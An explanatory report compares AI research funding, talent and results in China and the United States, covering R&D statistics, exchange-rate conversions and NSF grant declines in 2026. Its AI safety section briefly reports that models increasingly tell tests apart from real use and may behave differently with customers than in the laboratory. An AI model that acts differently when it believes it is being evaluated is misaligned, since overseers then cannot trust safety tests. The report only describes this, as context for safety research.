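# Universities, companies and AI research in China and the United States: funding, talent and results

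## How research money and trained people lead to AI models

The United States and China are the two largest producers of artificial intelligence (AI) models. In both countries, companies build nearly all of them. University researchers contribute less directly, by publishing methods, training people whom companies later hire, and testing the companies' models. Governments pay for much of this university work.

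*The 2026 AI Index Report*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, ranked China first in the number of AI publications and in citations to them. US organisations, however, produced 59 notable models in 2025, compared with 35 from Chinese organisations. Notable models are those that the research group Epoch AI hand-picked for their performance, historical importance or citations.

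### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A general model can handle many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions. Making a frontier model takes computing power (compute), data, methods and staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

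Developers first gather and clean a huge collection of text, images and other data. They then pre-train a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. As the network processes the data, an algorithm adjusts these strengths to reduce the network's mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers then refine the network in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the US company Anthropic, explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn to solve science problems and write code during post-training. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ (a one followed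 by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations to train.

Chips are the most visible expense in developing AI models, but staff are also a large one. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) broke down the full development cost of several earlier models, including experiments before the final training run. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total, research and development staff 29–49%, and energy 2–6%. Without the company shares that employees receive, the staff figure falls to 19–33%. Those models are now old, and AI systems have since taken over part of the staff's work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic proposed that companies report how much of their research AI performs.

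Methods are harder to price. They include ways to arrange the network, select the data and run the training. The best-known is the transformer, a network design that uses a mechanism called attention to give more weight to the most relevant parts of the input. Most leading models in both China and the United States use transformers.

### Basic research, applied research and experimental development

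Statisticians sort research by its purpose. The worldwide standard for doing so comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, in its *Frascati Manual 2015*. Research and development (R&D) has three types:

- **Basic research** is work whose main aim is new knowledge, with no particular application in view. A mathematician who studies why large neural networks do well on data they have never met is doing basic research.
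- **Applied research** also seeks new knowledge, but with a specific practical aim. An example is the search for a way to let language models read long documents with less memory.
- **Experimental development** draws on existing knowledge, and adds to it, in order to create or improve products and processes. An engineering team does this when it builds the memory-saving method into its company's next model and finds out whether it still works there.

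The type of research depends on the expected use of its results, whoever does the work. Universities do some development, and companies do some basic research. The OECD warns against treating the three types as successive stages, because knowledge flows between them in every direction. For instance, engineers may notice something odd in a trained model that gives theorists a new problem to study. Researchers usually publish basic findings, while companies often have reason to keep applied findings secret.

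Work counts as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Running a finished chatbot for customers does not qualify, however many chips it takes, and neither does copying a competitor's product to learn how it works. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) reported in *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) that some companies had stopped counting spending that did not meet the definition, which made the 2023 total meaningfully lower. Such choices are one reason people dispute national spending figures.

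Basic research received 15% of that $937 billion, applied research 19% and experimental development 67% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Universities have nearly the opposite mix. In fiscal year 2024, they spent 63% of their R&D money on basic research, 27% on applied research and 10% on experimental development, according to Gowder of SSTI, a US innovation-policy organisation.

### Who pays and who performs

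One organisation often funds research that another performs. The OECD recommends that countries build their R&D totals from the performers' reports, since performers know best what they spent the money on and in which year. The main national total, gross domestic expenditure on R&D, covers all the R&D that organisations perform in a country, whoever pays for it. If a Chinese company pays a Californian university for a research project, for example, the spending counts towards the US total.

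Confusing who funds research with who performs it leads to mistakes, especially about universities. The US federal government funded $142 billion of R&D in 2023, in constant 2017 dollars, according to NCSES. Universities performed only $44 billion of that, while federal laboratories and federally funded research centres performed $61 billion and businesses $27 billion.

US universities spent $117.7 billion on R&D in fiscal year 2024, in current dollars, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds*. The federal government paid $64.7 billion of this, the universities themselves $30.2 billion and companies $6.4 billion. These sums cover all fields of research, not just AI.

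### One grant, followed to a model

In a hypothetical case, a US government agency awards $600,000 over three years to a professor in Michigan who wants to reduce the memory that transformers need. The grant pays for a doctoral student, some of the professor's time and the rental of a few chips. In the second year, the student finds a way to skip much of the attention calculation with little loss of accuracy. The student tests the method on small models and publishes it with the code.

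Engineers at a company in California who read the paper cannot simply adopt the method, because small tests are a poor guide to large models. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought discussed this problem in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). Many innovations bring little benefit in small training runs, or even do harm, but become more useful as compute grows. In Davidson's made-up example, a network design is 1.1 times as efficient as the usual one in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A university with few chips could therefore discard a method that would have greatly helped a frontier model.

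The company spends $3 million of its own money on increasingly large test runs. Its engineers fix the method where it fails and build it into their next model. When the student graduates, the company offers them a job. The student knows things that the paper left out, such as which earlier versions failed and which settings mattered.

| Step | Who pays | Who performs | Entry in the R&D statistics |
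|---|---|---|---|
| Professor and student develop the method | US government | University | $600,000 of US university R&D |
| Engineers read the paper and code | No one | No one | None |
| Company tests and adapts the method | Company | Company | $3 million of US business R&D |
| Student joins the company's research staff | Company | Company | Salary counts as US business R&D |

These accounts do not connect the finished model to the grant. Establishing the connection would require following citations and job histories, or asking the engineers. Companies have also become more secretive. Stanford HAI found that developers no longer disclose the training code, dataset size or training time for several of the most resource-intensive models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

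### What universities supply, and what it costs

Universities supply ideas, people and independent testing, and the Michigan case includes the first two. R&D statistics give totals for each sector that pays for or performs research. These totals show what kinds of cost are involved, but not the price of one idea, one graduate or one test.

The cost of research includes wages, equipment and compute, plus a share of the university's buildings and administration. Funders do not always cover that share. According to NCSES, US universities spent $30.2 billion of their own money on research in fiscal year 2024, including $7.1 billion on these unrecovered costs. Much research produces nothing useful, so the cost of a useful method also includes the failed projects around it. Once a method is published, engineers anywhere can use it for almost nothing.

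Training a researcher takes years of teaching, supervision and student support, and the company that hires the graduate has usually paid little of the cost directly. National accounts understate the value of students' work because the OECD instructs statisticians to record what doctoral students receive for research, even if the same work would earn more on the open market. Two countries with equal numbers of students doing the same work could report very different spending because one pays its students less.

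Testing AI models requires skilled staff and compute, but access is often the scarcest input. Anyone can download and examine the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while outsiders studying a closed model depend on what the company lets them see. For example, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, received unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check them against that evidence. A university team that wanted the same access would probably have to accept similar terms.

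### What AI safety research covers

AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, and to measure the dangers they pose. Bengio and colleagues divide those dangers into three groups. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary errors to a loss of human control over an AI system. Systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market, arise from the wide use of AI across society.

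Some safety researchers design tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. Interpretability researchers study the inside of a neural network to learn how it arrives at its answers. Alignment researchers look for training methods that make a model act as people intend. Others work on safeguards around a finished model, such as filters that block harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. This makes testing less dependable, because a model that behaves well in the laboratory may behave differently with customers.

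Safety research overlaps with research that makes models more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to guide its training, can make the model less likely to give harmful advice and also makes it a better product. Counts of safety papers or safety spending therefore depend on whether they include such work.

### Why the two countries are hard to compare

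Statisticians assign research money to the country where the work takes place. Studies of talent usually assign people to the country where they took their first degree or where they work now, and Stanford HAI assigns models to countries too. But published ideas cross borders. In the invented case, engineers at a company in Hangzhou could read the Michigan paper on the same day as their Californian rivals and build the method into a Chinese model. The US government would have paid for an improvement in both countries' models, and the Chinese accounts would show only what the Hangzhou company spent on its own tests.

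US companies are also free to use published Chinese research. Stanford HAI attributes 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 to China, up from 33 in 2021. Dividing the number of models a country produces by its research spending is therefore a poor measure of how well its universities perform, because foreign research improved some of those models and some of the spending improved models abroad.

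Trained people, chips and unpublished results stay in one place longer than published research does. The student from Michigan can take a job in California or Hangzhou, but not both, and brings along know-how that isn't in the paper. A company's chips and unpublished test results also give it an advantage over a foreign reader of the paper. It is hard to say how much of the benefit from university research and training a country keeps for its own AI models when competitors abroad can read the published results for free.

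## How much each country spends on basic research

The United States spends more on basic research than any other country, and China comes second. Estimates of China's spending range from a quarter to three-quarters of the US level, depending on the exchange rate and whether they include company research.

### The latest national totals

Chinese organisations spent 3.93 trillion yuan on R&D in 2025, or 2.8% of gross domestic product (GDP), according to National Bureau of Statistics figures reported by China's state news agency Xinhua in *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026). Basic research accounted for 283.5 billion yuan, 13.3% more than in 2024.

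Many articles give a slightly lower figure for China's basic research because they rely on the National Bureau of Statistics' preliminary count. The bureau's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026), published in February 2026, put basic research at 277.8 billion yuan, or 7.08% of R&D spending. The final figure raises the share to about 7.2%. China's plan for 2021–2025 had aimed for more than 8%, according to Caixin's *China Poised to Overtake U.S. as Top Public Science Funder* (2026).

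Early returns from universities can be far off. *2025年科技统计工作总结与回顾* (2025), a set of slides reviewing the year's work, discusses the problem and was presented at a November 2025 training session for Chinese university statisticians. In one example, basic research spending grew by 24% in the early return and by 88% in the annual one. Sixteen provincial departments had to recheck their figures. Four corrected them, and twelve sent explanations.

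According to the latest NCSES figures, the United States spent $144.8 billion on basic research in 2024, or 14.6% of its $993.4 billion in total R&D spending. These figures are partly estimates, because NCSES asked companies in its 2023 survey how much they expected to spend the following year. The OECD plans to publish official R&D figures for 2025 on 31 March 2027.

The United States spent about 0.5% of its GDP on basic research in 2024, and China spent about 0.2% in 2025, a comparison that needs no currency conversion. The US figure is derived from total R&D spending, which the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) puts at 3.4% of GDP.

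### Converting yuan into dollars

Comparing spending in yuan and dollars requires choosing an exchange rate. At the average market rate for 2025, 7.14 yuan to the dollar, 283.5 billion yuan is $39.7 billion.

Most prices are lower in China, however, so $39.7 billion buys more research there than in the United States. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for this by comparing the prices of many goods and services to estimate how many yuan buy what a dollar buys in the United States. In March 2026, the OECD put the latest rate at about 3.5 yuan. Dividing China's spending in yuan by 3.5 gives $81 billion, about twice the earlier figure. Using price comparisons from 2020, the benchmark year for its national accounts data, the OECD gets a rate of about 4 yuan, which gives $70.9 billion.

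| Conversion | China, 2024 | Share of US spending in 2024 | China, 2025 | Share of US spending in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market rate (about 7.1 yuan) | $35.1 billion | 24% | $39.7 billion | 27% |
| PPP with 2020 prices (4 yuan) | $62.5 billion | 43% | $70.9 billion | 49% |
| Latest PPP (3.5 yuan) | $71.5 billion | 49% | $81.0 billion | 56% |

The 2024 columns are the fairer comparison because both countries' figures are for the same year. They use the final Chinese total of 250.1 billion yuan from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025). Converting that total at the latest PPP instead of the market rate raises China's spending from 24% to 49% of the US figure and reduces the gap from $110 billion to $73 billion. The two countries' spending would be equal only if 1.7 yuan bought as much as a dollar,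 which is far from any published rate.

Neither rate suits research well. The OECD warns that statisticians design PPPs for GDP as a whole, which includes rent, food and haircuts. Laboratories spend mostly on scientists, students and specialised equipment. Staff may cost less in China than in the US, but an imported microscope costs roughly the world price. If 30% of Chinese basic research money went on goods at world prices and the rest had the purchasing power implied by the latest PPP, the 2025 total would be about $69 billion. The 30% is only an illustration, but the example shows why the latest PPP may overstate what Chinese laboratories can buy.

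Even dollar figures converted at market exchange rates differ between news reports, because journalists often use the rate on the day they write. In March 2026, Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* put China's total R&D spending for 2025 at $569 billion. By October, the agency's figure was $584.5 billion. At the average exchange rate for 2025, the total comes to $550 billion.

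### China's lead in total R&D

The choice of conversion rate matters even more for total R&D spending, where the two countries are close. In March 2026, the OECD reported that China had passed the United States in 2024, measured at purchasing power parity (PPP). The National Science Board, using OECD data, put China at $1.028 trillion and the United States at $1.009 trillion.

China's lead is only 2%, and it disappears if research that costs a dollar in the United States costs more than 3.6 yuan in China. The OECD calculates that China would be at 90–95% of the US level with the 2020 price comparisons. At market exchange rates, it would be at about half the US level, up from 8% in 2004. This explains how Luo Qiushi, a statistician at China's own statistics bureau, could still call the country the second-largest R&D investor in October 2026.

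China's lead in total R&D comes entirely from experimental development. At 3.5 yuan to the dollar, Chinese organisations spent about $843 billion on it in 2024, compared with $668 billion in the United States. US organisations spent more on applied research ($180 billion compared with $123 billion) and about twice as much on basic research, which is the kind universities mostly do.

### Why US basic research in 2023 has three different totals

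NCSES put US basic research in 2023 at $138 billion. Other accounts give $120 billion or $78 billion for the same year.

The lowest figure, $78 billion, comes from the OECD and leaves out companies, covering only basic research in university and government laboratories. L. Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used it in *America Is Losing the Innovation Race*. *Why university research is crucial to US competitiveness* (2025), from the US think tank ITIF, attributed $64 billion of the $138 billion to universities, $46 billion to businesses and $28 billion to everyone else, including non-profit organisations and government laboratories. Reif's figure is consistent with this breakdown if government laboratories did about half of the last group's research.

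The $120 billion appears in an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's article. It is probably the full $138 billion adjusted for inflation since 2020. ITIF (2025) gave total US R&D in 2023 as $823 billion, 12% below NCSES's $937 billion, and the same reduction turns $138 billion into $121 billion. For China, Caixin's $53 billion for basic research and ITIF's $781 billion for total R&D also both imply a rate of about 4.3 yuan to the dollar, so the two publications seem to have used the same inflation-adjusted data.

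| US basic research, 2023 | What it covers | Chinese counterpart | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| $138 billion | All performers, in 2023 prices | About $65 billion, at 3.5 yuan to the dollar | 47% |
| $120 billion | All performers, probably in 2020 prices | $53 billion | 44% |
| $78 billion | Universities and government laboratories only | $57 billion | 73% |

The $57 billion figure comes from Hvylya's *Nine of the world's top ten research universities*, a summary of Reif's essay. It is larger than Caixin's figure for all Chinese basic research, so the two must use different prices. Comparing the Chinese figure from one row with the US figure from another is therefore meaningless.

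The bottom row is the most useful for comparing universities, although it includes government laboratories. China is much closer to the United States in that row because companies do a third of US basic research but apparently only about a tenth of China's. *Competing with China's Public R&D Model*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a similar result for university research of all types, putting Chinese universities' spending at about 74% of the US level in 2023. This must be a PPP comparison, since at market exchange rates the share was only about 37% even in 2024.

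### When China might pass the United States in government R&D

According to a Nature Index analysis reported by Caixin, Chinese government spending on R&D rose by about 90% between 2013 and 2023, to $133 billion at purchasing power parity, while US government spending rose by about 12%, to $155 billion. Robert Conn of the University of California, San Diego, whose research programme supplied the data, expected China to overtake the US in 2028 or around 2029.

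Caixin gives no method for the projection, but extending a straight line through the two end points gives a similar date. Chinese spending rose by an average of $6.3 billion a year over the decade and US spending by $1.7 billion. At that pace, the $22 billion gap narrows by $4.6 billion a year and closes in 2028. If spending instead kept growing at the same annual rates, 6.6% in China and 1.1% in the United States, China would pass the United States in 2026. Conn's dates therefore allow for some slowdown in China's growth.

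US budget cuts could lead China to overtake the United States sooner. The US government's R&D budget fell by 7.8% in 2025 after inflation, according to OECD data reported in November (Gibson 2026, *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D*). If actual spending fell by the same percentage, it would drop by about $12 billion, more than half of the 2023 gap. Spending may not match the budget exactly, since agencies may spend a year's allocation over several years, and Congress could also restore the money.

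Slower growth in China would push the date back. The Chinese government's science and technology spending grew by 5.3% in 2024 and 4.4% in 2025, less than the 6.6% average used in the projection. The comparison is imperfect because this budget category is much broader than government-funded R&D. China has also set a target of at least 7% average annual growth in R&D spending from 2026 to 2030, but that includes companies' spending as well as the government's.

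A revision of the PPP rate could affect the comparison more than either country's budget. If new price comparisons lowered all the Chinese figures by 10%, the straight-line projection of Chinese spending would not reach the US level until 2032. The change in the OECD's rates from 4 yuan per dollar to 3.5 is larger than 10%.

Governments pay for a great deal of development work as well as the "public science" in Caixin's headline. The US government committed $194 billion to R&D in fiscal year 2024, with 24% for basic research and 49% for experimental development, according to the National Science Board. China could therefore pass the United States in government R&D spending and still spend less public money on basic research.

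China would take longer to overtake the United States in basic research spending from all funders. If Chinese spending grows by 12% a year, about its average over the past two years, and US spending grows by 5%, close to its latest rate, China would catch up around 2035 at 3.5 yuan to the dollar. At the market exchange rate, it would catch up in the mid-2040s. Few budgets grow by 12% a year for that long, although China's draft central budget for 2026 included a 16.3% increase for basic research.

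### Who pays for basic research

The US federal government is still the largest funder of US basic research, but companies are catching up. The government paid $58.8 billion in 2024, or 40.6% of the total, according to the *Washington Update* of FASEB, a federation of US biology societies. Companies paid 34%. The remaining quarter came from universities' own funds, state and local governments, and non-profit organisations such as foundations.

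In 2012, the federal government funded 52% of US basic research and companies funded 21%, according to *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise* from the National Science Foundation (NSF), one of the federal agencies that fund this research. Universities depend on the government more than these national averages suggest. ITIF found that federal money covered over half of their basic research in 2023 and their own funds covered 28%. State and local governments, companies and non-profit organisations together covered 19%.

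China's annual communiqués on R&D spending report basic research spending as a single sum, without dividing it by funder. They do divide total R&D spending by who performs the work. In 2025, companies accounted for 77.4%, government research institutes for 11.6% and universities for 8.7%. Companies' large share is a poor guide to how much basic research they do, since most of their work is development.

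The communiqués also divide government spending on science and technology by level of government. Local governments spent 871 billion yuan in 2025, 66% of the total, and the central government spent 447 billion. This split is not a reliable guide to basic research, because the money also pays for other science and technology work, and a city may have different priorities from a national grant agency such as the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC).

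### Why basic research in AI is so hard to count

The national totals from NCSES and the Chinese statistics bureau have no separate entry for basic research in AI. To add one, statisticians would have to decide which projects are AI and which of those are basic. AI is both a field of study and a tool for other fields, so a biologist who trains a neural network to predict protein shapes might count as an AI researcher, a biologist or both. Basic research is also hard to separate from product development, because the same team may study why a training method works and use that method to improve a product.

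Governments in many countries give universities general funds with no stated topic, so a professor on a university salary can move from databases to language models without any change in the accounts. In 2025, about a third of government R&D budgets in OECD countries went to general funding of this kind or to research councils that cover many fields, rather than to goals such as health or defence.

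The best official figure for AI R&D in the United States covers companies, which spent $65 billion in 2023, according to the National Science Board. This was more than the federal government spent on basic research in all fields in 2024. NSF's figure for 2022 was $37 billion, counting only businesses with more than ten employees. Both figures include every type of R&D. Most company R&D is development, and roughly 6% of US companies' total R&D spending goes to basic research. If the same share applied to AI, companies would have spent about $4 billion on basic AI research in 2023. AI companies may differ a lot from the average, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

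The 2023 figure is also well out of date. Among 60 of the world's largest corporate R&D investors, software and computer services companies spent 23% more on R&D, after inflation, in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Gibson notes that company reports link much of the growth in digital industries to frontier AI models.

Chinese statistics allow only a much looser comparison. Chinese manufacturers of computers, communication equipment and other electronics spent 478 billion yuan on R&D in 2024, or about $67 billion at the market rate. This figure includes R&D on phones and other products that have little to do with AI, and excludes software and internet companies, so its similarity to the US figure of $65 billion is a coincidence.

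National totals give only an upper limit on public spending on basic AI research. US federal funding for all basic research was $58.8 billion in 2024, only part of which went to AI. Adding up individual AI grants from agencies such as NSF and NSFC gives a minimum, because it misses researchers whose salaries come from general university funds. In China it also misses money from local governments, which account for two-thirds of public spending on science and technology.

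## How US government money reaches university AI researchers

US professors who study AI usually apply to federal agencies for funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a major funder of university computer science, and the Department of Defense also supports the field. Congress sets each agency's budget, but the agency chooses which projects to fund and when to pay for them, so the number of new grants can change by a different proportion than the budget. In fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress cut NSF's budget by 3%, while the number of new NSF grants fell by more than a quarter.

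### From the president's request to a grant

The president proposes a budget each year, and Congress decides how much to provide. For fiscal 2026, President Trump requested $3.9 billion for NSF, 57% less than in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). A House committee proposed $7.0 billion and a Senate committee $9.0 billion. The final law gave NSF $8.75 billion. Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

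After the president signs the law, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must release the money before NSF can spend it, and may attach conditions. In 2026, OMB asked NSF for a detailed spending plan. Without one, NSF could pay only salaries and legally required expenses, according to OpenOMB's copy of the OMB document *Research and Related Activities*.

NSF publishes calls for proposals, which state the subject, the money available and the rules. One call for computing research, posted in July 2025, offered $280 million for an expected 600 grants. A professor writes a proposal with a research plan and a budget, and the university submits it.

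Other researchers then review the proposal for its scientific merit and its likely benefit to society. An NSF programme officer weighs their opinions and recommends which proposals to fund. NSF used to require at least three outside reviews. According to Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software, NSF has required only two since December 2025, its staff may write one of them, and reviewers no longer have to meet as a panel.

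If NSF approves the proposal, its grants office makes the award to the university, which manages the money for the professor. By making the award, NSF "obligates" the money, or legally commits to pay it. The university collects the money as the project incurs costs. A project can therefore use $600,000 of NSF's budget for this year even though the university will spend most of it in later years.

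The process can take more than a year. Agarwal (2026), in *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*, collected reports from members of the Association of American Universities, a group of leading research universities. At one of them, successful proposals had waited 395 days. A doctoral student planning to work on such a project could spend a fifth of a five-year degree waiting for it to start.

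### Overhead and student pay

A grant covers the direct costs of a project, such as salaries and computing, and part of the university's overhead, which is the cost of its buildings and administration. Each large research university negotiates an overhead rate with the government and charges it on most direct costs, with exceptions including student tuition and expensive equipment.

Suppose the university in the Michigan example has an overhead rate of 55%, and $60,000 of the $600,000 grant pays for tuition. Direct costs then come to about $408,000 and overhead to $192,000. In 2025, NSF tried to limit universities to a 15% rate, but a federal court struck down the limit. With the same direct costs, the university would have received only $52,000 for overhead at 15%. It would have had to find nearly $140,000 elsewhere or do without some of the services.

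Most of the direct costs go on people. A doctoral student working on a grant is usually paid as a research assistant, and the grant often covers tuition too. NSF also awards fellowships directly to students, worth $37,000 a year for three years on top of tuition, according to Scientific American. At the same rate of pay, one research assistant would cost a three-year grant $111,000 before tuition and benefits. In *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026), Marcel Agüeros, president of the American Astronomical Society, says that ordinary NSF grants exist mainly to pay junior researchers. Professors can therefore take on fewer students when NSF makes fewer grants.

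### NSF's computer science directorate

NSF divides its work among directorates, each responsible for a group of fields. The Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) covers most computing research, including AI. It had $989 million in 2024, about 11% of NSF's budget. In January 2026, it replaced its divisions with broader themes, listed in the University of Florida's *NSF Announces Reorganization* (2026). A professor working on new training methods for neural networks would probably now apply under Computing and AI Foundations, and one working on robots under Cyber, Physical, and Intelligent Systems.

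The CISE budget is a poor measure of what NSF spends on AI, because CISE also pays for research on databases, networks and programming languages, and other directorates also fund AI projects. In its fiscal 2026 request, the administration proposed cutting CISE by 65%, to $346 million, while raising NSF's AI spending by 3%, to $655 million. Even if CISE had spent its whole budget on AI, nearly half of the AI money would have had to come from elsewhere in NSF.

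By 5 July 2026, CISE had made 474 grants, 43% fewer than its average of 838 by the same point in 2021–2024, according to Agarwal. NSF as a whole was 63% behind, so computing had lost less than most fields. The gap may have been quite different by the end of the year, because NSF made almost two-thirds of its 2026 grants after 5 July.

### DARPA and the other defence funders

At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a programme manager, often a scientist on leave from a university or company, chooses a technical goal and invites teams to compete for contracts to reach it. DARPA pays in stages and can drop a team that misses its targets. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), by contrast, professors usually choose the question and reviewers judge whether it is worth funding.

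In 2017, DARPA started the Explainable AI programme to develop machine-learning systems that could explain their decisions to the people using them. It paid several university and company teams to try different methods, and other researchers tested the results on users. Professors who wanted to study other weaknesses of neural networks would have needed funding from elsewhere.

The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own research offices, which run programmes closer to NSF's. These offices fund many smaller projects that professors propose, as long as the subject has some possible military use. A university AI group with both these grants and NSF money is partly protected when one agency cuts back.

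Congress raised defence R&D funding by $4.9 billion in fiscal 2026 and cut NSF by $310 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. The defence increase equals more than half of NSF's budget, but little of it may reach universities because most defence R&D money goes to developing weapons and other equipment. The administration has also changed how defence research agencies pay for grants, which reduces the number of awards, according to Grant Witness (2026), a non-profit group that tracks federal research grants.

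### Why NSF made so few grants in 2026

NSF made an average of about 11,380 new grants a year in fiscal years 2021–2024. In 2025, it made about 8,650, the fewest since 1985. By 17 September 2026, it had made 6,200, according to Quinn (2026) in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*. The fiscal year had less than two weeks left, and Scott Delaney of Grant Witness said NSF had in effect finished making grants, so the final total is probably close to 6,200, about 45% below the 2021–2024 average. In August, *Nature* had expected about 6,100, as 文 (2026) reported in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*.

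Counts of NSF grants vary a little with the method. Ross (2026) explained in *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* that the long-run figures come from records of new awards, which include some renewals and some grants that moved with a professor to another university. Differences of a few hundred grants between articles are unimportant, but the drop since 2024 is far too large to come from a change in counting.

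Republicans on the House Science Committee replied in June that the total NSF had awarded was "very commensurate" with earlier years, but Grant Witness's data do not support this. By early July, NSF had committed $2.2 billion, compared with $2.7 billion a year earlier and an average of $3.4 billion in 2021–2024. By mid-September, the total was $6.3 billion, $1.8 billion less than a year before.

NSF can still turn its unspent research money into grants until the end of September 2027. It has two years to commit each year's research budget, although it normally does so in one, according to Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026). A budget document on OpenOMB lists an estimated $1.7 billion in research money carried into fiscal 2027. However, a laboratory that let its staff go in 2026 will not get them back by the September deadline.

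The largest cause was probably a decision to hold $1 billion of NSF's budget in a central account, so the directorates could not use it for their ordinary grants. An NSF employee told *Nature* that most of the money was for Grand Research Challenges, a new programme in areas such as AI and advanced materials.

The new projects that NSF approved in 2025 had total budgets of about $6 billion, according to Ross, or an average of $700,000 each. At that size, $1 billion would pay for roughly 1,400 grants. That is more than half of the drop in grants between 2025 and 2026, but only a little over a quarter of the gap between 2026 and the 2021–2024 average. So much of the longer decline must have other causes.

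NSF also told its staff to stop some grants that had already passed review. In June, managers in one unit learned that their budget was 30% below the 2025 level of $260 million. Van Deelen (2026) reported that a memo told them to withdraw recommended awards and added, "Please do not communicate anything to PIs" (principal investigators, the professors in charge of the projects).

Staff cuts caused further delays. Universities told the AAU that payments arrived late because agencies had lost the people who handled them. On 19 August, about 400 grants were still waiting in NSF's grants office. It is hard to say how many grants the staff shortage prevented, because NSF was also deliberately holding others back. NSF told Physics Today that two other factors were the autumn 2025 government shutdown, which had delayed its awards, and its new preference for larger, longer grants.

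### How paying in full reduces the number of grants

NSF can pay for a three-year grant in yearly instalments or commit the full amount at the start. Switching from instalments to full payment sharply reduces the number of new grants for a while, although it doesn't change what each professor receives.

An imaginary programme has $300 million a year and makes three-year grants of $600,000. If it pays each grant in yearly instalments of $200,000, it can start 500 grants a year. Each year it spends $100 million on new grants and $200 million on the 1,000 that began in the previous two years. When it switches to paying each new grant in full at the start, it still owes instalments on the older grants.

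| Year | Paid on older grants | Left for new grants | New grants | Grants running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | $200 million | $100 million | 500 | 1,500 |
| 1 | $200 million | $100 million | 167 | 1,167 |
| 2 | $100 million | $200 million | 333 | 1,000 |
| 3 | $0 | $300 million | 500 | 1,000 |
| 4 | $0 | $300 million | 500 | 1,333 |
| 5 | $0 | $300 million | 500 | 1,500 |

The programme commits $300 million every year, but over the first two years it makes 500 fewer grants than usual, which is a normal year's total. It makes 500 new grants again in the third year, but the number of running projects does not recover until the fifth. The money that would have funded the missing grants is held in the accounts of grants that have already started, to cover their later years.

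In some cases, NSF has also paid off the remaining instalments on older grants all at once, according to 文. If the imaginary programme did that in year 1, it would spend the whole $300 million on old grants and make no new ones. In year 2, it would make 500 new grants again. The total loss of new grants would be the same, but professors who applied in year 1 would have no chance of getting one.

In 2025, NSF committed $387 million to new graduate fellowships, up from $228 million in 2024, but the number of new fellows fell from 2,036 to 1,500. The amount committed per new fellow rose from about $112,000 to about $258,000. Grant Witness, which analyzed government spending records, concluded that NSF had begun to pay for all three years of the fellowship at the start.

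The effect on ordinary research grants is smaller than in the imaginary programme, because NSF was already paying for most of them in full up front. Full payment can also be sensible, because a laboratory with three years of money in hand doesn't depend on next year's budget, and NSF can plan without commitments left over from earlier years. A gradual change would have spread the loss over more years.

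If the switch were the only cause, the number of grants would soon recover on its own, but NSF doesn't seem to expect this. In its calls for fiscal 2027, it planned for over 30% fewer grants in astronomy, chemistry, materials research and mathematics, and 10% fewer in physics, Zhang reported. NSF noted that these plans depended on its budget.

### The shift towards technology

NSF has also moved money from its older directorates to the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which it created in 2022 to help turn research into products. Congress gave NSF's main research account $7.18 billion in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. Over that period, according to Widder's *TIP Was Sold as an Addition* (2026), TIP's part of the account rose from $618 million to $901 million, while the six older research directorates together lost $860 million, or 16%.

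TIP received only about a third of what the older directorates lost. Most of the rest went to polar research, support services and Integrative Activities, a budget line for work that crosses several fields. Widder's title is a little misleading, because the older directorates would have lost over $570 million even if TIP had gained nothing.

The social sciences lost 40% of their budget, biology 27%, the geosciences 22% and engineering 17%. Given the 2024 budgets, these cuts imply a combined loss of roughly 7% for the two remaining directorates, CISE and mathematics and physical sciences. Widder found that all six directorates, including CISE, lost more than the 5% limit, but AI researchers seem to have fared better than most of their colleagues.

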